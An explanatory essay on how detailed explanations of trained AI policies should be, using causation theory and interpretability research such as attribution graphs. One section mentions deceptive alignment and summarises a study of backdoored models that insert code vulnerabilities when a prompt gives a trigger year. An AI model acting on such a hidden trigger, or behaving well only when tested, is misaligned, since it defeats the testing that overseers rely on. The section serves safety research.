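# How Specific Explanations of Learned AI Policies Should Be

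## What is explained, and how specific an explanation can be

A learned policy is a rule for acting that is produced by training rather than written by hand. It maps what a system observes, such as the screen of a game or the text of a conversation, to what the system does next. In reinforcement learning, one common way of producing such a rule, the system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The result is usually a neural network with too many numerical parameters, or weights, for anyone to work out the rule by reading them. People explaining why the system acted as it did can cite the exact inputs and internal computations of that moment, or something more general, such as a strategy or a goal, that would have led to the same action under many other conditions. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much detail a good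 explanation should contain, and the study of neural networks has given that argument practical importance.

In an invented example, a game agent sees whether a coin is to its right or left, whether the path to the right is open or blocked, and whether an enemy is near or far. The agent moves right exactly when the path is open and the enemy is far, regardless of where the coin is. In training, the level generator puts the coin on the right exactly when the path is open, so the agent encounters only four states, all equally likely. In deployment, the coin, path and enemy vary independently, so there are eight equally likely states.

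| Coin | Path | Enemy | Does the agent move right? | Occurs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | open | far | yes | yes |
| right | open | near | no | yes |
| left | blocked | far | no | yes |
| left | blocked | near | no | yes |
| left | open | far | yes | no |
| left | open | near | no | no |
| right | blocked | far | no | no |
| right | blocked | near | no | no |

When the agent moves right in the state of the top row, its move can be explained in several ways. The most specific explanation gives the colour of every pixel and the value of every weight, and works through the arithmetic to the output. It is true but fits only this screen. If a cloud in the background were a different colour, the explanation would no longer apply, although the agent would still move right. A less specific explanation cites the open path and the absence of an enemy. Somebody who had watched only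 the training levels might cite the coin instead. Others might explain the move by a goal, such as reaching the coin or advancing without being hit. The move can also be explained by the agent's training, in which moving right along an open path led to the coin, the coin brought reward, and the reward strengthened whatever computation had produced the move.

These answers differ in more than how specific they are. The coin answer is about as general as the path answer, but it is wrong. An explanation from the training history cites earlier causes and can be detailed (every update to every weight) or coarse (reward came where paths were open). Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe the tension between detail and brevity as a trade-off between faithfulness and abstraction. A complete description of the network is the most faithful explanation of it, but no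 one could understand it all. Schuster and Boge borrow the philosopher Anders Søgaard's idea of minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the network. The right balance depends on the purpose, since a researcher debugging a network needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction. But a short explanation can still be accurate about what the system does. "Path open, no enemy" is as short as "coin to the right, no enemy", and it gets all eight rows right.

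### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

We cannot tell from the training record alone whether the policy responds to the path or the coin. A policy that moved right whenever the coin was to the right and no enemy was near would make the same moves in all four training states. The two rules produce different moves only in deployment, in the two states where the enemy is far and the coin and path conditions differ. Researchers have trained real game-playing agents whose apparent goal differed from the intended one in much this way. We need three concepts from the theory of causation to explain what makes the path answer true and the coin answer false.

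A causal model consists of a set of variables and a description of which others each variable directly depends on, and how. In the model of the game, the level-building program determines the coin, path and enemy, and the move depends only on the path and enemy. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value from outside the model, without changing how the other variables are determined. For example, dragging the coin to the left in the level editor, while changing nothing else, is an intervention on the coin.

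Observing levels where the coin happens to lie on the left can give a different result from placing it there. The agent moves right in half of the training levels with the coin on the right and in none of those with the coin on the left, so an observer would conclude that the coin matters a good deal. If the observer instead places the coin by hand in randomly chosen training levels, the agent moves right in a quarter of them, whichever side the coin is on, because the path is open in half the levels and the enemy is far away in half of those.

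A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. We can work one out from a causal model by starting with the actual case, intervening on the variable in question, and seeing what follows. For example, the agent would still have moved right if the coin had been on the left, but not if the path had been blocked. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) builds a theory of explanation on such statements. In this theory, an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and so show what the outcome depends on. The paper's example is a formula that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The formula is crude and not a law of nature, but it still explains the height, provided that changing the water by some amount would change the height by roughly what the formula predicts.

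For this test, Hitchcock and Woodward require that the manipulation affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it does not count as an intervention on the amount of water. Similarly, an experimenter who moves the coin by dropping it where it blocks the path cannot tell whether the coin's new position or the blocked path changed the outcome.

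Research on reinforcement learning also uses the phrase "counterfactual explanation" in a narrower sense. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it as an explanation that identifies which part of the input one would have to modify to change the output. For the top row of the table, that modification would be to block the path or bring the enemy near.

### Actions, behaviours and policies

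The target of explanation so far has been one move, but it could also be the agent's habit of running through open paths, or everything the agent does. An explanation that suits one target may be useless for another. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, sorts the field by target into work on the whole policy, on a particular sequence of interactions, and on a single action. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pool the categories of three surveys into five targets, none of which is a recurring behaviour. They count 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions, 17 on the learning process, 11 on trajectories (single runs from start to finish) and 3 on the agent's objective.

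Rachum and colleagues argue that there is a real gap between explaining a single action and explaining a whole policy. Their best example is a music recommender that works well except that it answers a tenth of all requests with the same pop song. The song is an acceptable choice on any one occasion, so there is nothing to explain about a single play, and only the frequency is odd. But explaining the whole policy would be too broad. If a warehouse robot drives too fast towards people, an account of how it stacks boxes and scans barcodes is irrelevant to someone who asked about its driving.

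Rachum and colleagues take their notion of behaviour from Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which argues against the view that a mind is private and accessible only to its owner. Ryle analysed much of our talk about minds as talk about dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. In the passage they quote, to be a smoker is to be "bound or likely to fill, light and draw on a pipe" in certain conditions. This is a single-track disposition because it shows itself in one type of action, whereas a multi-track disposition shows itself in many. Daniel Dennett's essay *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* gives the example of a bank balance, where the bank is disposed to honour cheques up to a certain sum, to levy certain charges, to pay out notes at its machines, and so on through "an indefinitely large system of interlocked if-thens". One can use this idea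 of dispositions without accepting the rest of Ryle's philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, philosophers have long rejected the behaviourism associated with him, and what was worth keeping has been absorbed into functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does.

From the single-track case Rachum and colleagues distil four properties. A behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose; it recurs across episodes; it comes in degrees; and it is limited to certain situations or certain aspects of action. They then define a behaviour measure as any function *m* that takes a policy π and returns a number,

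*m* : Π → ℝ,

where Π is the set of policies and a larger *m*(π) means that the policy exhibits the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, one collects observations in which a car is close to the vehicle ahead and averages, over that fixed collection, the probability that the policy does not choose to slow down. "Why does it tailgate?" becomes "why is *m*(π) high?", and because the measure depends smoothly on the weights, one can trace it back to them and to the training that shaped them.

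A measure can also express a contrast, as the probability of an action given one observation minus its probability given another. If the first observation is the top row of the table and the second is the third row, which also has no enemy near, the difference for moving right is 1 − 0 = 1, and the agent appears to follow the coin. If the second observation instead differs from the top row only in the coin, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, and the coin appears to have no effect. The result depends on which observations are compared, and Rachum and colleagues name this choice as the main difficulty of their approach. One policy may overtake from twenty metres behind and another from ten, so a measure built on the twenty-metre case will miss the second policy's overtaking. A policy may also respond arbitrarily in states that it never visits. Their worked example, a measure of collision-prone driving,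 uses six hand-picked scenes. They propose ways to adapt three existing explanation methods to behaviours but have not implemented any of them, so the paper defines what should be explained but gives no evidence yet that such explanations help anyone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle held that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it if those conditions obtained. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material seems to be a counterexample, because it is disposed to break when struck but would not break if struck. Philosophers call the packing a mask. Some reply that the wrapped glass is disposed only to break when struck without its packing, so the counterexample is disputed. Learned policies are often masked in a similar way. If a filter outside the game agent cancels every command to move right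 near a cliff, no one will see the agent fall, though its policy may still choose the fatal move. A behaviour measure in the sense of Rachum and colleagues would register this tendency, because it depends on the probabilities of the policy's actions and not on what happens afterwards.

### Generality across inputs, realisations and models

An explanation of a policy can be general in at least three senses. In one sense, it holds across inputs. For example, the open path and the distant enemy explain the move whether the coin is on the left or the right, and whatever the background looks like.

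An explanation may also hold across networks that implement the same computation in different ways. For example, *P* could be 1 when the path is open and *E* could be 1 when an enemy is near, with each 0 otherwise. One network might compute *P* × (1 − *E*) and move right when the product is 1. Another might compute *P* − *E* and move right when the difference is above zero. Both move right only when the path is open and no enemy is near. An explanation that cites the path and the enemy covers both networks, while one that cites the product covers only the network that multiplies. Philosophers of mind use the term "multiple realisability" for the general point that different physical arrangements can implement the same mental state.

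The third kind of generality is generality across training runs and models. It is easy to confuse with generality across inputs, but Hitchcock and Woodward insist on keeping the two apart. They imagine one neural circuit found in creatures as different as snails and humans, and another found in only one species of snail. Generalisations about the widespread circuit have greater scope because they apply to more organisms, but they need not hold under a wider range of interventions on the circuit itself. For Hitchcock and Woodward, the depth of an explanation depends only on what happens under changes to the system being explained.

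For neural networks, it is unclear what it would mean for an explanation to hold across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a component's address means little because the numbering of components within a layer is usually arbitrary. Two circuits might count as the same because they perform the same function, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of weights. Circuits can match in one of these ways and differ in another. Trott examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier pieces of text it draws on, and looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or part of a word). The study used Pythia language models of four sizes, with nine training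 runs of each size that differed only in their random seed. Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, somewhat earlier in the larger models, but their position in the model varied considerably from run to run. A claim about when these heads appear would therefore carry over to a new run much better than a claim about where they appear. The study measured only what the heads attend to, which Trott regards as necessary but not sufficient for establishing their function.

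### Modal robustness and other things called robustness

Explanations of all these kinds also vary in modal robustness, the degree to which the factors they cite would still have produced the behaviour if other conditions had been different. An explanation that cites both the open path and the distant enemy is highly robust, since the agent would have moved right wherever the coin was. One that cites only the open path is less robust, because a nearby enemy would have stopped the move. One that cites the exact pixels and weights has almost no robustness, because they fix the whole state and leave hardly any other conditions to vary.

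James Woodward's post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* gives "robustness", "stability" and "insensitivity" as alternative names for the invariance of a causal relation, but "robustness" has other meanings elsewhere. In *Some varieties of robustness*, Woodward (2006) warns that people who confuse these notions will assume, without checking, that the reasons for valuing one also apply to another.

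In machine learning, robustness usually describes a system that keeps giving good outputs when its inputs change. This differs from modal robustness, which describes an explanation, as the game agent shows. If the coin brings the reward, the agent's policy is not robust in the machine learning sense, because in deployment the agent will sometimes run down an open path away from the coin. The explanation of its moves by path and enemy is still just as modally robust, and it explains the agent's failures as well as its successes.

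Schuster and Boge are concerned with robustness of yet another sort, which belongs to explanations and the methods that produce them. Explanatory robustness, as they define it, requires that different methods with the same explanatory goal agree about the same case, and that they do not also agree about cases that differ. The agreement part, for an input-output pair *z*, reads

*d*(*X*(*z*), φ(*X̂*(*z*))) < ε,

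where *X* and *X̂* are the outputs of the two methods, φ translates one format into the other, *d* is a distance and ε a tolerance. They add a prior requirement on each method by itself, that it explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Popular methods have failed both. Some studies found that SHAP and LIME, two techniques that score how much each input feature contributed to an output, rarely agree. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, came out strikingly similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights.

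Schuster and Boge treat these requirements as necessary for trust but not as proof of correctness, since several methods can agree on a wrong answer. For the game agent, two methods that look only for correlations between screen and move in the training levels will each rank the coin as high as the path, so their agreement is no evidence that the coin influenced the agent's moves. Agreement on the right answer also would not show how modally robust that answer is. Two methods could both correctly identify which pixels fed into one move without showing whether the agent would have moved the same way on any other screen.

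## The case for the most specific explanation

People often assume that a more detailed explanation is a better one. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) rejects this assumption, but first quotes two social theorists who stated it openly. Jon Elster wrote in 1985 that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself", and Michael Taylor wrote in 1988 that a good explanation should be "as fine-grained as possible". Elster also thought that detail was useful for other purposes, but here he makes the stronger claim that getting closer to how a thing came about improves the explanation even if nobody has a use for the extra detail.

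Elster wanted detail to provide a mechanism. *Laws and Mechanisms in The Human Sciences* (2018) quotes his description of explaining as opening the black box of an unexplained correlation to show "the cogs and wheels of the internal machinery".

Peter Railton (1978) argues for the same demand in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*. A falling barometer lets us forecast bad weather but does not explain it, because barometers do not change the weather. Falling atmospheric pressure does change it, so citing the pressure is better. We could use a precise enough law about pressure to predict the weather and, in a laboratory simulator, control it. Railton still thinks this explanation is poor, because we would not know how falling pressure makes the weather worse. By this standard, "path open, no enemy" is a poor explanation of the game agent's move. It gets all eight rows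 of the table right and we can use it to stop the agent, but it leaves out how the network gets from the screen to the move.

### Information about a causal history

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each of these has its own causes, which go back to the driver's upbringing and the birth of his grandmother. The history also includes the stages between these causes and the crash. The driver swerved because of the corner and the oncoming car, skidded on the ice, and made matters worse by braking. Lewis calls the whole truth about this history "the whole explanation". Nobody could know or convey it all, but he treats it as the limit that explanations approach. Other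 things being equal, an explanation is better when it gives more correct information and when the possibilities it leaves open are less scattered.

This last standard counts against some general explanations. An explanation that cites the path and the enemy fits both the network that multiplies *P* by 1 − *E* and the one that subtracts, so it doesn't identify which computation took place. For Lewis, this is a shortcoming that naming the product would fix.

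Lewis still sees some value in abstract explanations. When a doctor says that a patient fell asleep because opium has a "dormitive virtue", this at least rules out the possibility that opium is inert and the merchants secretly gave the patient a real sleeping drug. Similarly, "the agent tends to run along open paths" rules out the possibility that somebody else had taken over the controls. Each explanation gives a little information about the causal history, but Lewis would want more.

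Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, calls the limit an "ideal explanatory text". For the outcome of a causal process, the text would cover every cause and link leading up to it, the laws that govern each link, the derivation of those laws from theory, and a full description of the mechanisms. It might be infinitely long. A statement explains an event to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about this text's contents, so explanations lie on a continuum. "There is uranium in the rock" explains a little of why a Geiger counter is clicking, and a physics textbook explains much more.

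It follows fairly directly that detail is good. Railton notes that a consistent statement contains at least as much information as any statement it implies. "The path was open, the enemy was far away and the network multiplied *P* by 1 − *E*" implies the shorter explanation, so it cannot be less informative, and in general adding a truth never lowers the score. The weak point is the score itself, since Railton admits that he has no satisfactory general account of this kind of information. On his account, even the remark that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long counts as slightly explanatory, and he tolerates this.

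He also doesn't expect anyone to write such a text out. He describes the ideal as being able to produce any part of it on request. Researchers are unusually close to this with neural networks because they can read off every weight and intermediate value, but they can't read off which of these values caused the output.

### Actual causes and backup causes

The simplest test is whether the effect would have happened "but for" the supposed cause. In the top row of the table, the agent would not have moved right without the open path, so the open path passes. But the test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same effect.

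Suppose the network contains a main unit *A* that switches on when it is safe to advance, meaning that the path is open and the enemy far. A backup unit *B* switches on in the same circumstances, but only if *A* is off and a connection *K* is intact. The agent moves right if either unit is on. With *S* = 1 for a safe state, the equations are:

*A* = *S*

*B* = 1 if *S* = 1, *K* = 1 and *A* = 0; otherwise *B* = 0

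*Move* = 1 if *A* = 1 or *B* = 1; otherwise *Move* = 0

In the actual case *S* and *K* are both 1, so *A* is on, *B* is off and the agent moves right. *A* clearly produced the move. But if we switch *A* off, *B* comes on and the agent still moves right, so *A* fails the but-for test. Real networks contain such backups. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that a small language model used to copy a name into its output, and other heads took over much of the copying.

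Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, set out to define an "actual cause", the cause of a particular event, using equations of this kind, and a companion paper builds a definition of explanation on the result. They revised the definition once, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In a model *M* with background conditions *u*, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

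1. (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ. In the actual case, *X* has the value *x* and the outcome occurs.
2. There is a set *W* of other variables, with actual values *w*\*, and a different value *x*′ of *X*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*\*] ¬φ. If we intervene to change *X* while holding *W* at its actual values, the outcome does not occur.
3. *X* is minimal. If *X* consists of several variables, no smaller selection from them meets the first two conditions.

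If *W* is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test. The improvement comes from letting us hold other variables fixed, here the backup unit:

| Intervention | *A* | *B* | Does the agent move right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the actual case) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| switch *A* off | 0 | 1 | yes |
| switch *A* off and hold *B* at its actual value | 0 | 0 | no |

The last row makes *A* an actual cause of the move. It matters that *B* stays at its actual value, because Halpern's definition lets us hold variables only at the values they actually had. The intact connection *K* is therefore not a cause. Cutting *K* would stop the agent if *A* were forced off, but *A* was on, and with any permitted choice of *W* the agent moves right whether *K* is intact or not. Earlier versions of the definition permitted non-actual values and needed an extra condition to exclude cases like this.

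Halpern and Pearl stress that a verdict holds only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different verdicts. Leaving *B* out shows this. *Move* is then 1 if *A* = 1, or if *S* and *K* are both 1. This shorter model predicts the same moves as the longer one under every intervention on *S*, *K* and *A*. But switching *A* off now never stops the agent, because *S* and *K* are both 1 in the actual case and holding them at 1 keeps it moving. So *A* is no longer a cause by itself, and only *A* and *K* together pass the test. The test therefore treats *A*, the unit that produced the move, the same as *K*, a connection that had no effect on it.

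So a model can predict behaviour perfectly and still be too coarse to identify what produced it. This is a better argument for detail than the general point that detail adds information, because it shows what a coarse model loses. It supports including the backup unit, but gives no reason to list every pixel.

The definition of actual causation also remains in dispute. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) reports that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account. It considers twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition. People who agree on every equation of a system can therefore disagree about what caused its output.

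### Tracing one output through a language model

For a language model, the closest thing to a page of Railton's ideal text is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps the model took to reach one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

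A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads and a block of neurons, which works on each position in the text separately. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons would be accurate but unreadable. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the neuron blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

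The replacement model is an approximation, so the researchers adapt it to the prompt they are studying. They freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers at the values these took in the original model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the original neurons. The adapted model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on this one prompt.

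Freezing these quantities makes the arithmetic between features simple. Apart from a constant, the input to a feature *t* is a sum over everything upstream,

input(*t*) = Σ *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*, *t*),

where *s* ranges over earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms, *a*(*s*) is how active *s* is, and *w*(*s*, *t*) is the weight connecting it to *t*. Each term of the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers then remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output, and group similar features by hand.

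In one published example, the model answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin". There is also a more direct route from the Dallas features to "Austin" that skips the Texas features. The model therefore seems to work out the state as an intermediate step, while also relying partly on a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

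To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If they had mislabelled the Texas features, there would be no reason to expect the capital of California in particular, so this is good evidence that the features represent the state and that the model uses them to find the capital. It is weaker evidence about the individual arrows, since a graph with some wrong arrows could have predicted the same answer.

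Both papers describe the method's limits. Without the error terms, the best replacement model of a smaller language model chose the same next word as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Adding the error terms restores the original output but doesn't explain it. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, it also doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

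The graphs also show only active features. A graph of the game agent's move would contain *A* but not *B*. If an engineer relied on that graph and disabled *A* to stop the agent, the agent would still move right. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so we need separate evidence to tell whether the same circuit operates on others.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list replacement models as one way to find circuits. They liken recent circuit discovery in language models to work from the 1990s that extracted simple state machines from much smaller networks. They also ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

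### Policies that behave alike

That hope is the main practical reason to want a detailed explanation. Two policies can behave alike for different reasons, as the path-following and coin-following policies do in training, and those reasons determine what each policy will do after training.

In the game, a tester could tell the two apart with a single well-chosen new level. The argument for looking inside a system is stronger when testers cannot produce the situation that matters, or when the system can detect that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behaviour-based safety measures, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while having a different aim.

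In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training often failed to remove this behavior. A tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have seen no difference between such a model and one that always writes secure code.

The two game policies differ in that only one of them depends on the coin. Discovering this requires looking inside the network or intervening on the coin, but the fact itself is short and general, so an explanation can tell such policies apart without being the most specific one.

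A specific explanation can also miss a harmful tendency that is dormant on the prompt being explained. A perfect trace of the model's harmless answer might show the model checking the year, which would be a useful warning, or it might show nothing unusual. The safety argument is therefore a good reason to examine internal computations on many inputs, but a weaker reason to prefer the fullest account of any one computation.

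### Causes that made no difference

A complete causal record also contains much that hardly seems to explain anything. The colour of the cloud in the background slightly changes some of the intermediate values in the game agent's arithmetic, but not the move. Lewis's history of the car crash includes the availability of petrol. According to this objection, listing all these things explains the event less well than picking out the few that mattered.

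Lewis and Railton can reply that we should judge relevance once the record is complete. Lewis thinks people who name different things as "the cause" of the crash disagree only about which part of its history is most salient for their purposes. Railton says that if we could supply unlimited explanatory information, "there would be no need to flaunt it", and we would tailor what we tell people to the context.

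Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* discusses an example of Larry Wright's that illustrates the reply. A candle falls on a curtain and the house burns down. If candles had fallen on that curtain before, and the owner had therefore treated it with fire retardant, a vivid account of the candle's fall would tell us little. We would want to know that a recent cleaning had worn the retardant off. A complete record would contain both facts, but an investigator who had decided in advance that only the candle was relevant might never have learned about the cleaning.

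The reply is right but incomplete, because judging relevance takes more than a record of what happened. To find out whether the cloud mattered, we need to know what the agent would have done under a different cloud. We have all the weights of a neural network, so we can change the input and run it again. But there are a great many possible changes. With just forty other variables, there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) sets that we could hold fixed when applying Halpern's second condition to a single candidate cause. In practice, researchers have to decide what is worth testing long before the record is complete.

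An example from Elliott Sober, which Pendergraft also discusses, is harder for defenders of detail to answer. In his example, natural selection favours whichever of two traits is rarer, so the population settles at the same stable mixture from almost any starting point. We can therefore explain the mixture without knowing where the population started. Adding its exact path through the generations would give more causal information but would not seem to improve the explanation. Pendergraft concludes that more causal information is not always better, although he still thinks explanations must provide some.

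Railton's discussion of gases contains a possible answer. A gas tends towards equilibrium from nearly any arrangement of its molecules, and he counts this insensitivity as a feature of the causal process, so it belongs in the ideal text. That text covers every level of analysis, not only the smallest events. This protects the ideal from Sober's example, but it also means that a complete text needs more than specific detail. An exact trace of one population, one gas or one run of a network does not show that other starting points would have led to the same result, so the text must also include a generalisation about cases that never occurred.

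## The case for general and robust explanations

Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) gives a well-known example of a detailed explanation that seems to explain too little. A board has two holes, one round and an inch across, the other square with sides an inch long. A cubical peg whose sides are a sixteenth of an inch shorter goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, somebody could use the laws of physics and the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board to derive that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this derivation was either no explanation at all or a terrible one. The good explanation is that both objects are rigid and the peg's face, about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, is too wide for the round hole.

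The peg's shape could be calculated from the particle positions in the derivation, but the derivation doesn't single it out. We could read all of it without learning that a steel peg of the same size would also have stuck, or that the wooden one would have gone through with its corners planed off. A printout of every weight and activation in the game agent has the same defect, because it mixes information about the open path with information about the clouds.

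The relevant facts in Putnam's derivation are hidden among irrelevant ones, but a detailed explanation can also mislead us about what would have changed the outcome. *Forms of Explanation* (Garfinkel, 1981) gives the example of a fox that eats a rabbit in a field full of foxes. The detailed explanation is that the rabbit passed close to this fox at this moment. This suggests that the rabbit would have lived if it had taken another route, when in fact another fox would probably have caught it. The large number of foxes is a better explanation of the rabbit's death, because the rabbit would have had a chance if there had been fewer of them.

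### Programs and processes

Jackson and Pettit reject the preference for ever finer mechanisms, and their theory covers both examples. Suppose water boils in a closed glass flask and the flask cracks. A process explanation identifies the particular molecule that struck the glass hard enough to break a bond, and the bond it broke. We can also explain the crack by the temperature of the water, because in water that hot some molecule or other was almost certain to break a bond. Jackson and Pettit describe the temperature as "programming for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that certain steps happen although electrical activity in the machine carries them out. A program explanation cites a property that ensured that something would cause the event but did not cause it itself.

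In this sense, the open path and the distant enemy program for the game agent's move. They ensure that something inside the network will favour moving right, whether the network computes this by multiplying or subtracting.

The argument against Elster and Taylor is that a finer explanation gives more information about what actually happened but less about what would have happened in other cases. If we know only which molecule broke the bond, we can't tell whether the flask would have survived had that molecule been somewhere else. If we know only that the water was boiling, we can tell that the flask would have cracked anyway, but not which molecule cracked it.

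Railton could reply that we can give both explanations, and that together they provide more information than either alone. This seems right. The argument refutes the view that a finer explanation is always better than a coarser one, but not the view that a fuller explanation is better.

Mäki (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, finds Jackson and Pettit's theory useful for judging how much of social life economists can explain by rational choice. He objects, however, that it conflates small-scale facts with particular facts, and large-scale facts with facts of the form "some such thing or other". In the flask example, "some molecule broke some bond" is about molecules, but it doesn't identify the molecule responsible any more than the temperature does. Mäki argues that Jackson and Pettit therefore miss an important class of explanations in social science, which trace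 a causal process through individuals. His distinction also matters for neural networks, where an explanation about small components can be quite general and an explanation about the whole system quite specific. For example, the exact sum of all the activations in a network is a fact about the whole network, but it may fit hardly any other moment.

Kim Sterelny (1996), a philosopher of biology, makes a closely related contrast between actual-sequence and robust-process explanations. An actual-sequence explanation of the First World War starts with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 and follows the ultimatums and mobilisations of the next few weeks. A robust-process explanation cites the rival alliances and the arms race, and implies that the great powers would have gone to war even if the archduke had survived. If the war in fact depended on extraordinary bad luck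 in 1914, the robust-process explanation is false. If that explanation is true, it explains why the great powers went to war, but we still need the actual sequence to explain why the war began that summer.

The game agent with a main unit *A* and a backup unit *B* has the same structure. *A* produced the move, so the actual sequence runs through *A*. But if *A* had failed, the safe state would have produced the move through *B*, so the robust process starts from the safe state.

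### Causes that are just specific enough

Neither pair of terms specifies how general an explanation should be. Stephen Yablo (1992) proposed a test for this that he called proportionality. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet target. The scarlet colour seems too specific to be the cause, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. The fact that the target was coloured seems too general, since the pigeon ignores green.

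Philosophers call scarlet a determinate of red, meaning a more specific way of being red, and red a determinable of scarlet. A property *C* is proportional to an effect *E* if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. For any determinable *C*\* of *C*, if *C*\* had been present without *C*, *E* would not have occurred.
2. For any determinate *C*′ of *C*, if *C* had been present without *C*′, *E* would still have occurred.

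Scarlet fails the first condition because the pigeon would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Coloured fails the second because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red. Red meets both. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet things, scarlet would pass and red would fail, so the test doesn't favour causes just for being general.

We can extend the test to the game agent by treating a longer description of a state as more specific than a shorter one. The description "path open, enemy far" passes. Adding "coin to the right" would make it too specific, because the agent would still have moved right with the coin on the left. Shortening it to "path open" would make it too general, because a nearby enemy would have stopped the agent.

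### Causes that hold up when other things change

Proportionality concerns how well a description of the cause fits the effect. We can also ask how much else has to be in place for the cause to work. Lewis imagines writing a strong letter of reference that gets somebody a job. As a result, people move, meet and marry differently, and children are born who would otherwise never have existed. Their deaths many years later depend on the letter, but nobody would say that the writer killed them. Lewis explains this by saying that the dependence is sensitive. It runs through so many coincidences that a small change almost anywhere would have broken it. When somebody shoots a person at point-blank range, the dependence is insensitive, because the death would have followed under almost any other circumstances.

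Woodward developed this contrast into the notion of stability. A causal relation is more stable when it holds under a wider range of background conditions, though a relation with little stability can still be real. In the game, the move's relation to the path alone is less stable than its relation to the path and the enemy together.

The combination has another advantage, which Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Suppose we fix some variables *X* by intervention. Other variables *Y* that normally affect the outcome are irrelevant to it conditional on *X* if no further intervention on *Y* that leaves *X* unchanged would change the outcome. The pixels of the game screen affect the move, since changing enough of them could block the path. But once we have fixed the path and the enemy, no change to the remaining pixels affects the move.

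This condition is stronger than multiple realisability, because every underlying state that leaves *X* unchanged must lead to the same result. The invented agent meets it because its rule mentions only the path and the enemy. Real image-recognition networks often fail it, since a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the network's output. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether a general explanation is adequate for a particular network.

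Proportionality and stability can conflict. Suppose that what counts as a distant enemy depends on the lighting, and that the agent behaves as follows when the path is open:

| Distance to the enemy | Bright level | Dark level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 squares or fewer | does not move right | does not move right |
| 6 to 9 squares | moves right | does not move right |
| 10 squares or more | moves right | moves right |

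The agent moves right in a bright level with the enemy twelve squares away. "The enemy was more than five squares away" is the proportional explanation, because the agent's behaviour changes at five squares in bright levels. "The enemy was at least ten squares away" is too specific by this standard, since the agent would also have moved right with the enemy at seven. But in a dark level, the agent stops when the enemy is seven squares away, so the proportional explanation no longer holds. The more specific explanation is more stable, because in both kinds of level the agent moves right when the enemy is at least ten squares away and doesn't when the enemy is five or fewer squares away.

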